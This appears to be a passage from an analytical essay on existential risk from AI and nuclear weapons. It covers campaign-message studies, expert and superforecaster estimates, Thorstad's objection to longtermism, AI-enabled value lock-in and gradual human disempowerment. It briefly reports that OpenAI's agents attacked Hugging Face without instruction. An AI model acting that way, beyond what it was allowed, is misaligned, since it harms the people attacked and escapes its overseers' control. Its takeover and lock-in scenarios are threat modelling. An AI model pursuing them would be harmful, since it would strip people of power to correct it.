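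### Which warnings move people

These disputes matter to campaigners because a message that avoids distracting people may also fail to persuade them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 of these questions, so they saw each message about three times.

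The messages covered six themes, three messages to each. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Even adults under 25 ranked existential risk fourth out of six. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, which the researchers take as a sign of grandparents' concern. Those grandparents may have been thinking of grandchildren already alive.

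Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They say they have not tested these explanations on AI. They use the last to explain why the 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinion about nuclear war. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has comparable memories of a superintelligence.

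Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which raises public awareness of AI risks, one at the campaign agency Blue State, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe AI could cause human extinction, and they hope everyday worries will win support for safety tests, audits and liability rules that would also guard against a catastrophe. They therefore have no obvious motive to play down messages about extinction, but they have an interest in showing that some kind of campaign would work.

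The researchers' method ranks messages only against one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still motivate many people. It also records what people say would make them act, which may not match what they do. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain, so the top-ranked theme might produce few petitions.

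Their strategy also reverses the usual complaint about diversion, because people who fear extinction would be talking about jobs and chatbots. A father who signed a petition to protect his daughter from a manipulative chatbot might feel misled if he learned that the organisers mainly wanted to prevent human extinction, though they could avoid this by telling him before he signed.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote before September 2026, when Coxon reached a very large audience with the kind of message they had expected to fail. By then the attack on Hugging Face had given people a real event to picture, which may be why they listened. Coxon's success does not show that people will stay interested.

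A longer argument can change some minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised objections with him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

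The 89 respondents chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50 per cent to the range around 70 per cent, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them.

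The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median answer was already 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper on the talk's effects. He and Kestin acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that, although the survey was anonymous, people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. They asked the second set of questions straight after the event, with no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted or led anyone to act.

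### Concern for posterity and the wish to leave a legacy

Psychologists have studied concern for later generations more directly, though the studies cited here that link it to legacy and practical choices are about the environment. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, surveyed 771 Americans. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with seven statements about future people, first for people living 1,000 years from now, then for those living 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. The researchers called someone a longtermist if they scored above 75 for the first period and no lower for the later ones. About a quarter of participants qualified.

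On seven-point scales, these people cared more than the others about leaving a legacy (5.57 versus 4.86) and were more likely to cope with climate change by looking for ways to address it (4.91 versus 4.00). They were both more anxious and more hopeful about it. They were less likely to avoid the subject, so they weren't just giving high answers to every question. The survey shows only that these attitudes go together. Caring about posterity might lead people to work on climate change, or that work might lead them to think about posterity.

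Syropoulos and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people with strong intergenerational concern showed more moral concern for present-day outsiders as well as for distant generations. If concern were a fixed quantity, one would expect them to show less concern for present-day outsiders. But the participants were ordinary survey respondents, so the finding does not refute the charge of neglect against the wealthy donors whom Torres criticises.

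Inoue, Himichi and colleagues (2021), in *People prefer joint outcome prosocial resource distribution towards future others*, asked 824 Japanese adults to divide imaginary points between themselves and a stranger. Of those the researchers could classify, 13 per cent usually chose the largest combined total when the stranger lived in the present, even if the stranger got more than they did, and 44 per cent did so when the stranger lived 40 years in the future. Most of the others preferred equal shares, and few were selfish in either case. However, the points had no value, and a stranger living 40 years from now could already have been born.

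An experiment in China came closer to testing an appeal. Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, divided 230 people into three groups. A writing task encouraged one group to think about having a lasting effect on others and another to think about being well remembered, while the third group was a control. Each person then got ten tokens to keep or put into a shared forest fund. If the person and two computer-controlled players together contributed at least 15 tokens, later players would receive resources and the game would continue.

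People who had thought about having an effect gave 6.48 tokens on average, compared with 5.67 in the control group. Those who had thought about their reputation gave 6.01, which was too close to the control group to rule out chance. Zha and colleagues suggest that reputation mattered less because the choices were anonymous. The wish to have an effect added less than one token out of ten. Three people each giving the control group's average would already have passed the threshold, whereas protecting a real forest would require a larger sacrifice.

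The results may not carry over to AI or nuclear weapons. Zha and colleagues note that the wish to leave a legacy motivates people only when they believe they can change what happens. Someone can plant a tree and expect it to outlive her, but she may see no way to influence a missile treaty or a company's next model. An appeal to legacy could also encourage the people with the most influence over AI to develop it faster, since the head of a laboratory might well think that a machine that cured cancer was the best thing he could leave behind.

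## How large the risks are and how long they last

On all five views, how much people should do about AI and nuclear weapons depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the danger will pass. Even critics who call the subject a diversion would have a weaker case if the chance of extinction were one in ten than if it were one in a million. Nobody can measure these probabilities, because neither AI nor nuclear weapons have yet caused a global catastrophe. Researchers therefore ask for estimates from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

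### Estimates for AI and for nuclear war

In December 2024, AI researchers answered a survey from the research group AI Impacts about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a survey it began in 2016. The median answer was 10 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

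For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 on the chance of a more precisely defined event, in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period. The experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

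Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked participants to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. Participants thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause.

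| Survey | Event | Period | Sample | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power | No end date | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | AI experts | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | Before 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% |
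| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | Before 2045 | 41 superforecasters | 1% |

The AI and nuclear estimates in this table cover different periods and events, so they do not show that AI is twice as dangerous as nuclear war. The nuclear estimates cover only about 20 years. They also count much smaller disasters, since 10 million people are about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, while 10 per cent would be about 820 million. The event in the AI Impacts survey includes outcomes in which everyone is alive but humans have permanently lost power.

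Estimates of the risk of an "AI catastrophe" are much higher when the term includes less severe harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. But they could count a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, which is about what a single severe hurricane can cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050.

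### The estimates of 2020 and 2022

An earlier contest allows a fairer comparison because the same superforecasters judged both technologies by the same standards. The Forecasting Research Institute held it from June to October 2022 and described the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the 169 participants made forecasts about both catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

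Toby Ord had published his own estimates in *The Precipice* two years earlier. They are for the risk of any existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, in the century from 2020.

| Event | Experts, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Ord, within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people | 12% | 2.1% | – |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of people | 8% | 4% | – |
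| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 1 in 10* |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 1 in 1,000* |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | – |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 1 in 6* |

*Medians from the 2022 tournament beside Ord's 2020 estimates. An asterisk marks estimates for existential catastrophe.*

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Both judgements can be right, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors far from the targets, whereas a hostile superintelligence might go after any survivors.

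Ord's estimates are one careful person's judgement, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent.

The surveys do not show a steep rise in experts' fear since then. AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent in the 2022 tournament, and a newer panel gave 10 per cent in 2026, even when assuming rapid progress. The median in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2 per cent (the 2023 figure that Kestin and Soares report) to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few people change their answers. None of these surveys took place after the attack on Hugging Face.

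### Why experts and trained forecasters disagree

In the tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe nearly six times as high as superforecasters did. Nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 five times as high. One likely explanation is that people who fear a technology have more reason to spend a career studying its dangers. Forty-two per cent of the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction is a common topic, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

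Selection may also affect the AI Impacts survey. Its organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the previous round, in 2023. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others have refused for the same reason, the published medians are too high. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

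*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different concern, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. This would not necessarily lower the estimates of danger, because researchers who expect very capable machines soon may also worry more about them.

Superforecasters also differ in method, usually starting from how often something similar has happened and then adjusting for whatever is new. That gives them a better starting point for predicting wars than for predicting machines that have never existed. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* summarises a later check on the tournament's predictions about AI progress. Both groups had underestimated that progress. On average, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred a probability of only 9.7 per cent, while the experts gave 24.6 per cent.

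That record is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk less weight, though it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Someone can foresee that AI will soon pass a mathematics test without knowing whether it will harm people. Superforecasters also don't always give lower estimates than experts. In 2026 they put the chance of a smaller disaster, with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 at 70 per cent, eight percentage points higher than the experts did.

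Members of the public were more optimistic about the smaller disaster, giving it a 35 per cent chance. But they gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 a 10 per cent chance, twice the experts' figure. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, similarly found that 400 American voters rated existential dangers from AI as more likely than 120 AI experts did. Those 120 were a small fraction of the 8,000 experts the researchers had invited.

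The public may find very small probabilities hard to express. In one comparison, ordinary respondents' median estimate of existential risk fell from 5 per cent to one in 15 million when the researchers changed the phrasing, a drop too large to reflect a real change of opinion. Phrasing probably affects specialists less, but it still changes their answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date moved to 2098.

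AI researchers can also consider extinction fairly likely without giving it much attention. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent of whom named existential risk as their main worry about AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Equal shares of respondents to that survey, 34 per cent each, favoured faster and slower development over the next five years.

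### Individual estimates in 2026

In 2026, several researchers publicly gave their own estimates of the risk from AI, including Hinton (10 to 20 per cent) and Hubinger (more than 10 per cent within ten years). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down.

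Averaging these figures makes no sense. Spread evenly, Hubinger's estimate comes to at least 1 per cent a year and Williams's to about 33 per cent a year. Irving's can't be converted into a yearly risk. Williams was also describing a world without regulation, so his estimate for the world he expects could be much lower.

These numbers also come from people who chose to speak. A colleague who put the danger at one in a thousand would have had little reason to announce it, and few reporters would have quoted him. Surveys miss people who don't reply, but everyone who does reply has answered the same question. Details can also change in the retelling. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes to Anthropic researchers an estimate of more than 10 per cent "this decade", but Hubinger's post, quoted further down, refers to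 the *next* decade, a period more than twice as long.

AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, who may have worked with systems that outsiders have never used. These insiders' warnings are valuable as reports on what the systems can do. But whether everyone dies would also depend on governments, armies and rival companies, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of those.

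### Why nobody can check a forecast of extinction

People can't check estimates of the risk of human extinction against how often it happens, because humanity can die out only once and nobody would be left to compare the estimate with the outcome. They can check a weather forecaster this way, by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days she gives a 10 per cent chance of rain.

Surviving the century would also give us little evidence about which extinction forecasts were better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.4 per cent. If people are still alive in 2101, that outcome had a 90 per cent probability on the first forecast and 99.6 per cent on the second. Someone who trusted the two equally in 2026 should then think the second has a 52.5 per cent chance of being the better guide, up from 50 per cent.

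Researchers can instead test forecasters on events that happen more often. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using predictions made in 1988 and 1997, some of which reached 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve forecasts a generation ahead on some subjects. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, which gave those specialists examples to learn from, and there are no such examples for human extinction.

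The estimates are therefore best treated as a record of what informed people believe. They are good evidence that the danger is not negligible, but they don't help much in deciding whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

### How a yearly risk adds up

The *hazard rate* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 90 per cent.

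A girl born in 2026 might live to 80 and have a granddaughter born in 2086. The table shows the chance of no catastrophe in each period.

| Yearly risk | Before the granddaughter's birth (60 years) | In the girl's lifetime (80 years) | In a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 45% | 37% |
| 0.25% | 86% | 82% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.05% | 97% | 96% | 95% |

The nuclear experts' estimate of 5 per cent by 2045 is equivalent to about 0.25 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent a year. If those rates never changed, the girl's chance of seeing nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people would be 18 per cent on the experts' estimate and 4 per cent on the superforecasters'. She would probably survive such a war, since most people would.

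A risk of 1 per cent a year is close to the bottom of Hubinger's range for extinction. Someone who lived with that risk from birth would be more likely than not to die in the catastrophe before the age of 80. However, Hubinger gave a figure for only ten years and did not claim that the risk would continue at that rate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures suggest that the yearly risk might not stay constant. With rapid progress, the AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. That is roughly 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, the total by 2100 would be about 14 per cent. With slow progress, the implied risk rises from about 0.02 per cent a year before 2030 to 0.05 per cent between 2030 and 2050, then falls back to 0.02 per cent.

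But a falling estimate does not prove that the experts expect the world to become safer. Suppose an expert thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and is certain that the rate is constant. If a century passes without a catastrophe, she should become 71 per cent confident in the lower rate. She would then forecast a lower risk for the next century than she did for the first, even though the yearly risk had not changed.

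### Thorstad's objection

The longtermist argument depends on the risk falling far below its present level. At the present birth rate, it would take about 77 centuries for the trillion people in the earlier calculation to be born. If humanity faced Ord's one-in-six risk in each of those centuries, its chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million.

David Thorstad turned this problem into a general objection. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century, and suppose that a century counts only if humanity gets through it. Let *W* be the expected value of the whole future. With probability 1 − *r*, people survive this century, gain *v*, and then face the same prospects again. So:

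*W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*), which gives *W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Getting through this century is therefore worth *v* + *W*, which equals *v*/*r*. Now suppose a safety project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is:

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

With *r* at one in six, the future is worth 5*v*. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent, from 16.7 to 15 per cent, raises that value to 0.85 × 6*v*, or 5.1*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only *v*, because the next century would be as dangerous as before.

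The answer does not depend on the size of the risk. A pessimist thinks there is more danger to remove this century but also a shorter future to protect, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. This result is awkward for longtermism, because pessimism about extinction is usually part of the case for it.

A gain of 0.1*v* is worth ten years of human life across the whole planet, which would justify a great deal of spending. But it is far smaller than the vast values that lead people to strong longtermism. Allowing for progress does not change this much. If every century were better than the last by the same amount, with values of *v*, 2*v*, 3*v* and so on, the gain would be *f* × *v*/*r*, or 0.6*v*.

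### Whether the danger will pass

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Ord gave his one-in-six estimate for a single century and thinks humanity could reach safety afterwards. Longtermists often call the present a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is *r* this century and a lower *s* in every later century, getting through this century is worth *v*/*s*, and the gain from the project becomes *f* × *r* × *v*/*s*.

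| How long the one-in-six risk lasts | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| This century only | 1.7*v* | 16.7*v* | 167*v* |
| Five centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.1*v* | 80*v* |
| Twenty centuries | 0.15*v* | 0.6*v* | 5.3*v* |

*Gain from cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent. If the danger never falls, the gain is 0.1*v*.*

Ord put the total risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 a century, so the right-hand column describes a world in which people have almost entirely stopped endangering themselves. The gains are very large only if the risk falls soon and very far. Thorstad doubts that longtermists have good enough reasons to expect this.

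Their best reason is that humanity will make the transition to superintelligence only once, and if engineers learn to control the first superintelligent machines, they might use the same methods in all later ones. Safe machines could also help people prevent wars and plagues. But someone would have to make every later builder use those methods, even as computing became cheaper. A government or machine with the power to enforce that for thousands of years would come close to lock-in.

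Some economists expect growing wealth to make the world safer. In Jones's model, people become less willing to risk their lives for extra income as they get richer, so they might also spend more on protection. This reasoning works better for seat belts, where the buyer gets most of the benefit, than for preventing extinction, where every country can hope that another will pay. The United States, the world's richest large country, still has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

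Settlements on other planets might survive a nuclear war on Earth, but none exist yet, and a self-sufficient one may be centuries away. Distance would also give them little protection against a superintelligence that could build spacecraft.

None of these reasons suggests that nuclear danger will end on its own, since a later government could always rebuild the warheads an earlier one dismantled. The danger from AI therefore seems more likely to pass than the danger from nuclear weapons, unless AI changes how states deal with each other.

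Longtermists can reply that they don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose someone gives only a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.01 per cent after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at one in six. Her expected gain is about 1.8*v*, nearly 18 times Thorstad's figure. The reply is fair, because nobody can rule out a safe future, but almost all of that gain comes from the 1 per cent chance, which is a guess. Doubling or halving it would nearly double or halve the answer. The objection to basing a decision on guessed probabilities and enormous stakes therefore applies here too.

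Thorstad's objection does not weaken the case based on people alive today, because Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers only the next decade and gives the same result whether later centuries are safe or deadly. For those who see each generation as a trustee, a permanent danger is even worse to pass on than a temporary one.

It also gives longtermists a reason to choose projects whose protection lasts. If a project cut the risk by 10 per cent in every century instead of only this one, the gain would be about 0.67*v*, nearly seven times as much. An inspection system might then be a better investment than a one-off safety test, provided that later governments maintained it.

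## Whether one generation can settle the future for the rest

An inspection system that later governments could not abolish would protect people for longer, but it would also deny those governments a choice. Many people who worry about AI fear a much worse version of this, in which humanity survives but later generations inherit a world they cannot change. Someone might use AI to make a regime permanent, or people might hand over so much work and authority to machines that humans had little influence over what happened, without anyone planning it.

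The economist Robin Hanson thinks writers should distinguish a single power that takes over and forbids change from open competition that settles on whichever values spread best. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he complains that MacAskill mixes up the two. The distinction matters for prevention because breaking up concentrated power would help against a takeover but might make competition fiercer.

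### How a regime could outlive its founder

Dictatorships often end because dictators die. Francisco Franco tried to make his regime in Spain outlast him by choosing Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and having him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped bring about a democratic constitution, which Spain adopted in 1978. Regimes also depend on people who can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

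Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove both weaknesses. They think an institution run by AI as capable as human minds could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

A ruler would begin by recording his goals in more detail than any law could. Franco's successors could reinterpret or ignore his words, but a ruler with advanced AI could train a system on his views, test it on thousands of hard cases, and save the complete system. Officials in 2300 who were unsure what he would have wanted could start a fresh copy and ask it.

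He would also have to keep the record from decaying. Computers can do this by storing several copies and correcting any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular place between checks, the chance that at least two go wrong there is about three in a trillion. Keeping more copies, far apart, would reduce that chance further. Human traditions have no equally reliable method, because each pupil may understand a doctrine slightly differently from the teacher.

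The saved goals would have no effect unless somebody enforced them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a leader with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on far fewer human supporters. Older AI systems could test each new one for loyalty before giving it any power. The regime would also need to be strong enough to defeat outsiders. Finnveden and his co-authors suppose it has overwhelming economic and military power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it.

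They mostly claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It also requires engineers to give AI systems goals reliably, which they apparently cannot do yet, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Research that solved this problem would make AI less likely to escape human control, but it would also give a would-be dictator a capability he needs.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill says he thinks the settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings could also fix the future. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country that was briefly ahead might seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, obtain up to a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and outgrow every rival without a war.

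People could also lock in their values through carelessness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine that companies had trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s, when many people saw nothing wrong with racist and sexist views. If those systems had taught children and advised governments, later generations might have found the views much harder to discard. Today's values probably contain mistakes that are equally hard for us to see.

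In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill says he is not confident that such events will happen, but he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a fall of a third narrows the typical spread of possible outcomes by only about 18 per cent. On his estimate, then, people in 2100 would still have a great deal left to decide.

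### How people could lose influence without a tyrant

Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A shop stocks coffee because people can pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say that labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. They argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could end this dependence.

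Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs. Companies that keep human managers will then lose business to companies that do not. Students will see little point in training for work that machines are about to do, so employers will have fewer skilled people to hire and will automate more. As wages fall, households will have less to spend, and companies will increasingly produce for other AI-run companies.

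Governments would then need people less too. They now rely on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. The future government might still hold elections, but automated police could stop a protest before it put any pressure on ministers.

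Taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income would keep people fed, but they would then depend for food on the government they were supposed to control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be richer than ever but have little influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which machines outbid them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs.

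Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, described a similar process in a Harvard lecture on 22 October 2026. He adapted the lecture into an essay, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any competitor that employs people. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a strong reason to hand control to the AI systems. If this happened throughout the economy, markets might serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

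This example has a gap, because shareholders who leave a company to its managers still own it and can replace them. They would lose control only if they could not take it back, perhaps because nobody understood the business any longer or because any interference would ruin it.

Ball calls the expected end of "human primacy" a silent consensus because he thinks many people in the industry assume it but seldom say so. Some have discussed it openly. Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* quotes Elon Musk's prediction that in the long term AI will be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans". In 2017 Sam Altman named two possible futures, one in which people merge with machines and one in which they get digital intelligence started and then fade away. Two people's remarks do not prove a consensus, but they show that Ball did not invent the idea.

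Meta's Alexandr Wang publicly rejected this future on 22 November, a month after Ball's lecture. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he thought people's choices over the next year would shape the future of humanity. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Wang found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as them, but he thought AI could give everyone more power over their lives. If he is right on both points, people will have to avoid building such a system.

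Wang did not promise that Meta would avoid it. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, complained that Wang offered no alternative, and called for companies to stop training new frontier models while governments negotiated a deal with China. In another post, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all labs to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming. She was more afraid of the people who control the software, which is closer to a fear of lock-in by a ruler than of a handover.

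### Three generations of one family

Suppose Ruth, a tax official, was born in 1990, her daughter Nina in 2026 and her granddaughter Ada in 2060. AI gradually takes over their country's economy and government, without a coup or catastrophe. The table shows what each woman can still do at 40.

| Power | Ruth in 2030 | Nina in 2066 | Ada in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Elects ministers who direct human officials | Elects ministers who rarely overrule AI advice | Elects ministers who cannot change what the systems do |
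| Work | Earns a salary and pays tax | Lives mainly on a state payment | Has never had a job that anyone needed her to do |
| Object | Can strike, and the police can refuse to break it up | Can protest, but a strike would cost nobody anything | Faces automated police who can prevent a protest |
| Repair | Can return to checking tax returns by hand | Can ask retired officials to train new ones | Knows nobody who could run the ministry |

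Ruth's ministry might have a good reason to adopt AI, such as fewer mistakes in tax bills. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Nina's generation has lost much of its influence but could still get it back, so it does not meet that test. Ada could meet it if her country cannot turn the systems off without also cutting off its food and electricity.

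The power to repair may disappear without anyone noticing. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) uses the term "capability debt" for what builds up when an organisation maintains its output but cuts the apprenticeships and expert review that keep people competent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which institutions treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, delegate more of it, and leave people too unpractised to challenge the results.

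A dictator might remove these powers in a different order. He could abolish elections in 2040 while Ruth still had a job, and use automated police to break her strike. Ruth would at least know whom to blame, but Ada might find only a long series of sensible decisions. On the trusteeship view, Ada would still have a fair complaint even if she lived comfortably.

### Why a settlement might break

Attempts to bind later generations have a poor record. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that about half of national constitutions last less than two decades. The American constitution has lasted since the 1780s, but the country has amended it 27 times and fought a civil war. Religions last longer, partly because their scriptures can be copied unchanged, but believers still reinterpret them. In 1965 the Catholic Church endorsed a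 right to religious freedom that nineteenth-century popes had condemned.

If half of constitutions fail within 20 years, their risk of failure is about 3.4 per cent a year. An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years would need a risk about 50,000 times lower, and nothing in political history suggests that this is possible. But a regime with an even chance of lasting 500 years, or about 20 generations, would need a risk only about 25 times lower. The fear of lock-in is therefore reasonable even if the most extreme claims about how long it could last are wrong.

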